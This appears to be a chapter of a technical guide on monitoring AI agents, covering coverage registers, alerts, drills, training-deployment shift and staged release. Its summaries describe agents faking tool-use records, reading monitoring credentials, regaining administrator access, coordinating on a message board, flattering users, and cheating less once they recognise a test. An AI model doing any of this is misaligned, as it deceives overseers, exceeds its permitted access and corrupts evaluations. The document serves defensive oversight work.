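Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI by staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators reconstructed the agents' behaviour from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remedies, so their work does not confirm the estimate of a day's warning. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol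 for the analysis, and they found mistakes in its work.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to falsify records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues, however, found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These cases were small tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the transcripts. The two findings could both be true if the logs accurately recorded a command and a result that did not come from it. To catch this, a monitor needs to compare the transcript with a second record from outside the agent's container.

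In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks assessing how much of OpenAI's agent activity was monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring. They had access to the company's code and the monitors' prompts, and they found several new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports their estimate that roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was monitored. These findings describe the system as of July 21, before the August changes. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

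There is a practical risk that agents will interfere with monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A team should keep the monitor's accounts, logs and paging system where the agents' credentials don't work.

METR has also raised doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists a section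 of the company's report about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, so OpenAI was not the only company with gaps in its monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers can find weak arguments by reading documents, but to find a workload the documents omit, they need the kind of access Rein and Kaufman had. A company that wants a useful outside review should let reviewers see its list of running jobs and choose some to trace through the monitor.

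### A coverage register

A coverage register lists every workload in which a model can use tools, including evaluations, data generation and old checkpoints. Here is part of one for a team that trains the login agent.

| Workload | What the agents can reach | Rollouts last week | Share monitored | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on bug repairs | Sandbox | 900,000 | 100% | On-call engineer |
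| Engineers' coding assistant | Company code and the internet | 60,000 | 90% | On-call engineer |
| Security evaluation | Sandbox and a shared package server | 40,000 | 0% | Nobody named |

Overall monitoring coverage is 95.4%, but the agents tasked with breaking into software have no monitor. The team should therefore report coverage for each workload and base the required coverage on what the agents can do and access.

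The number of rollouts should come from the system that launches jobs, because a monitor cannot count rollouts it never receives. The team can test the whole path from rollout to alert by planting a harmless but forbidden command in each workload every day and checking that the right person gets the alert. OpenAI is adding automated tests of this kind to its controls.

The register should also record which models derive from which. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint from that family.

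### Severity levels, owners and drills

OpenAI plans to set separate severity thresholds for containing a problem immediately, correcting it during training and correcting it before the next run. A smaller team could use similar levels.

| Level | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The agent uses credentials nobody gave it, or reaches a system outside the sandbox | Page the on-call engineer; pause the workload unless someone rules out the alert within 30 minutes |
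| Serious | The agent searches for a way onto the network, or leaves notes for other agents | Stop the affected rollouts; the owner reviews them the same day |
| Routine | The agent weakens a test or looks up the published repair | Correct the reward or the task before the next training interval |

Repeated events should raise the alert level. One agent's note in a shared folder may be an accident, but a reply from a second agent means the isolation has failed. Responders can spot such a pattern only if research and security staff record events in the same log and search it before closing an alert. In OpenAI's case, a search on July 5 could have found both earlier sightings of a message board. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

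A rollout can also become more dangerous as it goes on. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi argues that each new capability an agent acquires should prompt a fresh decision on whether the task should continue. Obtaining an administrator's password should therefore trigger a review even if the agent hasn't used it.

Each workload needs a named owner and a deputy. The on-call engineer should be able to pause it without asking either of them, since a mistaken pause usually wastes some hours of computing. A mistaken restart can repeat the incident, so restarting should need approval from someone who isn't responsible for the run's schedule.

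A drill shows whether these arrangements work. Suppose the team plants a critical event, and the alert takes 12 minutes to arrive, the engineer takes 8 to respond and 25 to decide, and the last process stops 20 minutes later. In those 65 minutes, 1,000 agents each making a tool call every ten seconds would make 390,000 calls. Some drills should happen at night, and some should include a checkpoint missing from the register.

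### Stopping and restarting

When the team stops a run, it should save the logs and the containers' state before deleting anything, then revoke every credential the agents could have read. Ending the rollouts isn't enough. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

Before a restart, the person approving it should have evidence that

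- the team has closed the route the agents used and searched for others like it;
- nothing the agents wrote remains in storage that new agents can read;
- the monitor covers this workload, and a planted event has reached the on-call engineer;
- the checkpoint predates the behaviour, or tests show that further training has removed it;
- agents have a safe way to give up on impossible tasks.

The last condition would have mattered in July, when 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI now trains its models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop.

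The first run after a restart should be small enough for people to read a good share of the rollouts. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, then ran smaller experiments before restarting its large training run on August 28.

### The cost of false stops

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the company's monitoring will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. When this happens, users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks run through the API stop.

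When a training team pauses a run, the direct cost is idle hardware. Suppose a run uses 1,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each. A false alert that pauses it for an hour wastes $3,000, and five such alerts a week waste $15,000, or about 3% of the week's $504,000. If pausing on a real alert would prevent $5 million of damage, a one-hour pause is worthwhile when at least one alert in about 1,700 is real. Stopping the same run for two weeks after an incident would cost about $1 million, as much as 336 one-hour pauses.

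The calculation leaves out the effect on staff. People who find that 19 pages in 20 are false may start dismissing them without looking, including the real ones. If pages become too frequent, the team should improve the detector or add another automated stage before paging anyone. It can also make each pause less disruptive by stopping only the affected type of task and saving the containers so that rollouts can resume.

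False stops can also distort the training data, as timeouts can, if the team drops the paused rollouts or scores them as failures. The team should therefore log "paused by monitor" as a separate stop reason, and resume or rerun those rollouts once it has cleared the alert.

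## Detecting differences between training and deployment

An agent that did well in training can do worse in deployment. Suppose the login agent repaired 71% of bugs in its last evaluation but only 58% in its first month with customers. The customers may bring different tasks. The product may run the agent in a different harness or with different tools. The model may have changed since the evaluation, or the reviewers may now judge repairs by a different standard. Each cause needs a different remedy, so the team tests for one at a time and holds the other three fixed.

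| Cause | Example for the login agent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks and users | Fewer small bugs, more database migrations | Apply the old success rate for each type of task to the new mix |
| Different harness or tools | The product cuts test output after 200 lines | Run the same model on the same tasks in both harnesses |
| Changed model | The servers round the weights to save memory | Run both versions on the same tasks in the same harness |
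| Changed standards | Reviewers now reject repairs that come without a new test | Have today's reviewers judge stored repairs from the time of the evaluation |

### When the task mix moves

The *population stability index* measures how far a mix of categories has moved. If pᵢ is the share of task type i in training and qᵢ is its share in deployment, the index is

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Suppose training consisted of 70% small bugs, 20% new features and 10% database migrations, while customers bring 50%, 25% and 25%. The three terms are

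- small bugs: (0.50 − 0.70) × ln(0.50/0.70) = 0.067;
- new features: (0.25 − 0.20) × ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.011;
- migrations: (0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.137.

They add up to about 0.22. A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so this one is moderate.

The index doesn't show whether the agent's results will suffer. If the agent succeeds on 80% of small bugs, 60% of features and 30% of migrations, its overall success rate was

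0.70 × 80% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.10 × 30% = 71%

in training, and in deployment it becomes

0.50 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 30% = 62.5%.

The agent is as good as before. If it also succeeded on 80% of migrations, its overall success rate would fall by only one point, from 76% to 75%, for the same index of 0.22.

The new mix therefore explains 8.5 of the 13 points that the login agent lost, and the team has to find another cause for the other 4.5. The calculation assumes that tasks within each type are as hard as they were in training, which may be wrong if customers write vaguer bug reports than those in the training set. To check, the team can run the original model in the training harness on a sample of customers' tasks. If it repairs fewer than 80% of the small bugs, customers' small bugs are harder than the ones in the training set.

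Small samples inflate the index. With 20 task types and 100 tasks in each sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.4, well above the usual threshold for a large change. The team can find its baseline by drawing two random samples of the same size from the training data and calculating the index between them.

### Classifiers that look for any difference

The index covers only the categories someone has defined. A *two-sample classifier test* can also detect differences outside those categories. The team mixes equal numbers of training and deployment tasks, trains a classifier to predict which set each task came from, and measures its accuracy on held-out tasks. If the two sets are alike, its accuracy will be about 50%. With 400 held-out tasks, accuracy would seldom exceed 55% by chance. In the example above, a classifier given only the task type could reach 60% by predicting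 "training" for small bugs and "deployment" for everything else.

Many of the differences this test detects don't matter. The classifier may reach nearly 100% accuracy because every sandbox uses the same directory name, or because the deployment tasks have later dates, and neither changes how hard a bug is to fix. Large samples also make trivial differences detectable. With 10,000 held-out tasks, even an accuracy of 51% is probably not due to chance.

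The team should therefore find out which features the classifier uses, remove the harmless ones and train it again. It can then check whether the agent does worse on the training tasks that look most like deployment. To make the training set resemble deployment, the team can weight each training task by c/(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the task came from deployment. A task with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4. The weighted success rate estimates how often the agent will succeed with customers, if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and the training set includes every kind of task that customers bring.

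The test can also miss important differences. Suppose one customer task in 1,000 gives the agent access to a live database and no training task does. Recognising every such task would raise the classifier's accuracy only from 50% to 50.05%. Detecting rare, dangerous conditions requires a rule that checks for them directly.

### Changes in the harness, the model and the standards

Changing the harness alone can shift results more than the task mix did in this example. In the *Terminal-Bench 2.0* comparison cited earlier from *Roller*, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately simple harness, and 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the size of the effect may differ for current models. On another benchmark, WildClawBench, the difference between harnesses reached 18 points.

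Teams often change the model and the harness in the same release, and the effect of one change can hide the effect of the other. In the invented example below, the team ran all four combinations of old and new model with old and new harness on the same tasks.

| | Training harness | Product harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 71% | 64% |
| New model | 74% | 72% |

In the full table, the product harness lowers the old model's score by seven points and the new model's by two. Fixing the harness would gain seven points for someone using the old model in the product, nearly as much as the eight gained by switching to the new model. Someone who compared only the old release with the new one would see a rise from 71% to 72% and conclude that little had changed.

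The model changes throughout training, as the section on run metrics describes, but it can also change afterwards without an announcement. The team can detect this by regularly running a fixed set of tasks on the deployed model. Suppose two versions each attempt the same 200 tasks, and 24 tasks pass only with the old version while 10 pass only with the new one. The success rate has fallen by seven percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one comparison in 40, so a team that runs the comparison daily and flags such splits should expect a false alarm roughly every six weeks.

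To test whether standards have changed, reviewers judge old and new repairs together without seeing the dates. If they accepted 71% of 300 repairs last year and accept 63% of the same 300 now, they have become stricter. Giving half the reviewers the old guidelines shows whether the change comes from the written rules or the reviewers' own habits. A reward model's scores reflect the standard in its training labels until the team retrains it, and a hidden test suite gives the same result even if customers' expectations rise.

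### A verbal habit that spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change in a model's behavior that no benchmark had detected. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words when they looked into the complaints. In ChatGPT, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming, and the company did not investigate further at the time.

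The words became even more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI split the production counts by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT, whereas a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities.

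The system prompt for the Nerdy personality included an instruction to use playful language, which explained part of the pattern. But "goblin" and "gremlin" had become more common from one model to the next, so the investigators suspected training. They compared outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained either word with outputs on the same task that contained neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no such bias would have done so in about half.

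That didn't explain why the words also appeared for users who had never chosen the personality. OpenAI tracked outputs with and without the Nerdy prompt through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, although only outputs with the prompt had earned the reward. Developers then used some of the model's rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so later training taught the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

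OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to its coding product. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality prompt. It is less clear how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused rollouts, because OpenAI does not describe a training run that left out only one of them.

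This fault was easy to count because it showed up as a harmless word. A coding agent could pick up a habit such as catching every exception and continuing, which would spread in the same way but be harder to notice. The team can search for such a habit the same way, by counting how often it occurs in production, splitting the counts by product setting, and comparing rewards for rollouts on the same task with and without it. The team also needs to record which model wrote each fine-tuning example so that it can remove the affected examples.

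### A release that flattered its users

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a model whose fault had shown up in tests, but only as vague unease among testers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to GPT-4o reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

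The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward calculated from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

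Some invented numbers show how a small change can tip the balance. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery pays when

0.5w > 0.3(1 − w),

that is, when w is above 0.375. Raising the weight from 0.35 to 0.40 would reverse what the policy learns.

Three checks could have stopped the release.

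| Check | Result | Why the release went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked flattery |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures included thumbs ratings, the kind of signal that training had just rewarded |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other two results |

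The A/B test was the least independent of the three checks. A policy trained to earn approval will do well on a test of approval, for the same reason that it does well on the reward model it was trained on. The experts were not told to look for flattery, and some worried more about the change in tone, but theirs was the only check that did not depend on a score.

OpenAI watched early use for two days before changing the system prompt on Sunday night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

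### Replaying real traffic before release

Ordinary users' requests triggered both faults, and a developer can test a new model on such requests before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this.

1. They draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying information.
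2. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response.
3. An automated auditor searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Graders with fixed instructions count each known kind, which gives a forecast of how common it will be.
5. After the release, the same graders check real traffic, and the team compares the result with the forecast.

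OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For the kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time, while predictions based on the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. The typical replay forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7, but the worst errors were far larger.

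For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Replay is more useful as a warning that something is about to change than as an exact measurement.

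The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations, so any remaining difference from production had to come from the replay environment. They then compared this replay with one of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, so that only the conversations differed. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect their sampling software, which differed from the production software. They have since corrected it.

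Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change live systems, so running an unreleased model on those systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools when replaying about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. The model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only copies of network services. A second model saw a real and an imitated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the first model lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

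This is a two-sample test with a language model as the classifier. The researchers had improved the imitator and the classifier in turn over eight rounds, so a classifier not used in those rounds would be a harder test. GPT-5.4, replayed on its own sessions, misbehaved about as often as it had in production, which is more reassuring than the classifier result.

Replay regenerates only the next turn, so it doesn't show how users would adapt to the new model. Replaying old conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a tool introduced later. Replay misses rare failures too. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI puts the practical detection limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

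A team without its own traffic can start with public conversations. The average forecast using WildChat, a public set collected in 2023 and 2024, was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent production data. WildChat contains chats, not agent sessions, so a team building a coding agent would do better to record a few hundred sessions with its own engineers.

### Releasing in stages

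A staged release gives a new model to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests, which suited models that work for shorter periods, had not covered. Many of the individual steps looked acceptable, and only the whole sequence showed what the model was doing.

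OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model remembered instructions less well during long rollouts, and trained it to improve. A new monitor reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

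The replay tested the safeguards on the same kind of incident that had shaped them, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle new kinds of failure. Staging user access also does nothing about work done before release. OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day it linked the breach at Hugging Face to its own agents, which were taking part in evaluations.

The size of each stage limits how rare a failure it can detect. As with reading random rollouts, 3,000 tasks without a serious failure rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. At 300,000 tasks a week, that rate would mean 300 serious failures a week. A team that cannot accept that many needs an intermediate stage. It also needs to keep the previous version ready to run, since even OpenAI took a day to restore GPT-4o's earlier version.

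### Models that recognise tests

Test results are a good guide to deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's work. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

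A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its own audits to see whether this awareness affected behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed a link between awareness of the test and a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

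Researchers can measure a cue's effect on behaviour directly by adding or removing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

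*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models it studied behaving less safely in safety tests than in comparable production work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This fits fairly well with the Fable 5.2 finding, since the line that changed that model's behaviour also named what the benchmark measured. A model may look safer than it is if it guesses a test's purpose correctly, and less safe than it is if it guesses wrongly. A team therefore can't treat its test results as either the best or the worst case.

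More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled almost every transcript from traditional evaluations as a test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The cues were often as simple as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`. A team might dismiss such differences after a classifier test because they don't make the task harder, but they matter if the agent can use them to recognise a test.

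In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated AI laboratory where a coding agent works as a research assistant. The models they tested could not reliably tell its runs from real deployment. Those models included Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and GPT-5.2. None of these is recent, so a team should repeat the check with each new model. It can also run the login task twice, once unchanged and once with a line stating what the test measures, and report the difference beside the score. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists replayed deployment, monitoring and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests.

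### Training on feedback or buying new labels

A team that has found a gap can close it by training on data from deployment. Cursor does this with Composer, using users' reactions to produce an updated model about every five hours. Training then uses the real tasks, harness and policy, which shrinks three of the four differences. The fourth, the difference in what counts as good, can grow because users judge by their own standard. GPT-4o was trained on such reactions and became worse by OpenAI's standard, although users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

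Frequent updates make this harder to control. OpenAI took about three days after the GPT-4o rollout began to conclude that something was wrong. If a model is updated every five hours, a fault that takes three days to notice passes through about 14 updates, each trained on reactions to the one before. Rolling back then means discarding the feedback collected during those updates as well as the model.

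The slower alternative is to relabel at regular intervals. The team draws a fresh sample of customers' tasks, has annotators compare the current agent's work using written guidelines, and retrains the reward model. If three annotators judge each of 500 comparisons at $10 a judgement, a round costs $15,000, and monthly rounds cost $180,000 a year. Annotators can run the code and notice faults that users don't report (see the section on labelling agents). But the reward model goes out of date between rounds, and annotators may not know what a customer wanted.

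The team can use the same sample to decide whether to relabel. Suppose the reward model matched 75% of 500 held-out labels when the team built it and matches 68% of 500 new ones. The fall is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. If the annotators also agree with one another less than they used to, the responses in each new pair may be closer in quality, in which case a new reward model would not help much.

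GPT-4o and Composer have different users, and neither case compares the two methods on the same agent. The GPT-4o case is still a strong reason not to use the same signal both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. A team can use customers' reactions to find failures and choose which tasks to label, then take the reward mainly from the labels. If it trains on reactions continuously, it should keep a relabelled sample out of training, test every update on that sample before release, and stop updating when results on it fall while users' ratings rise.
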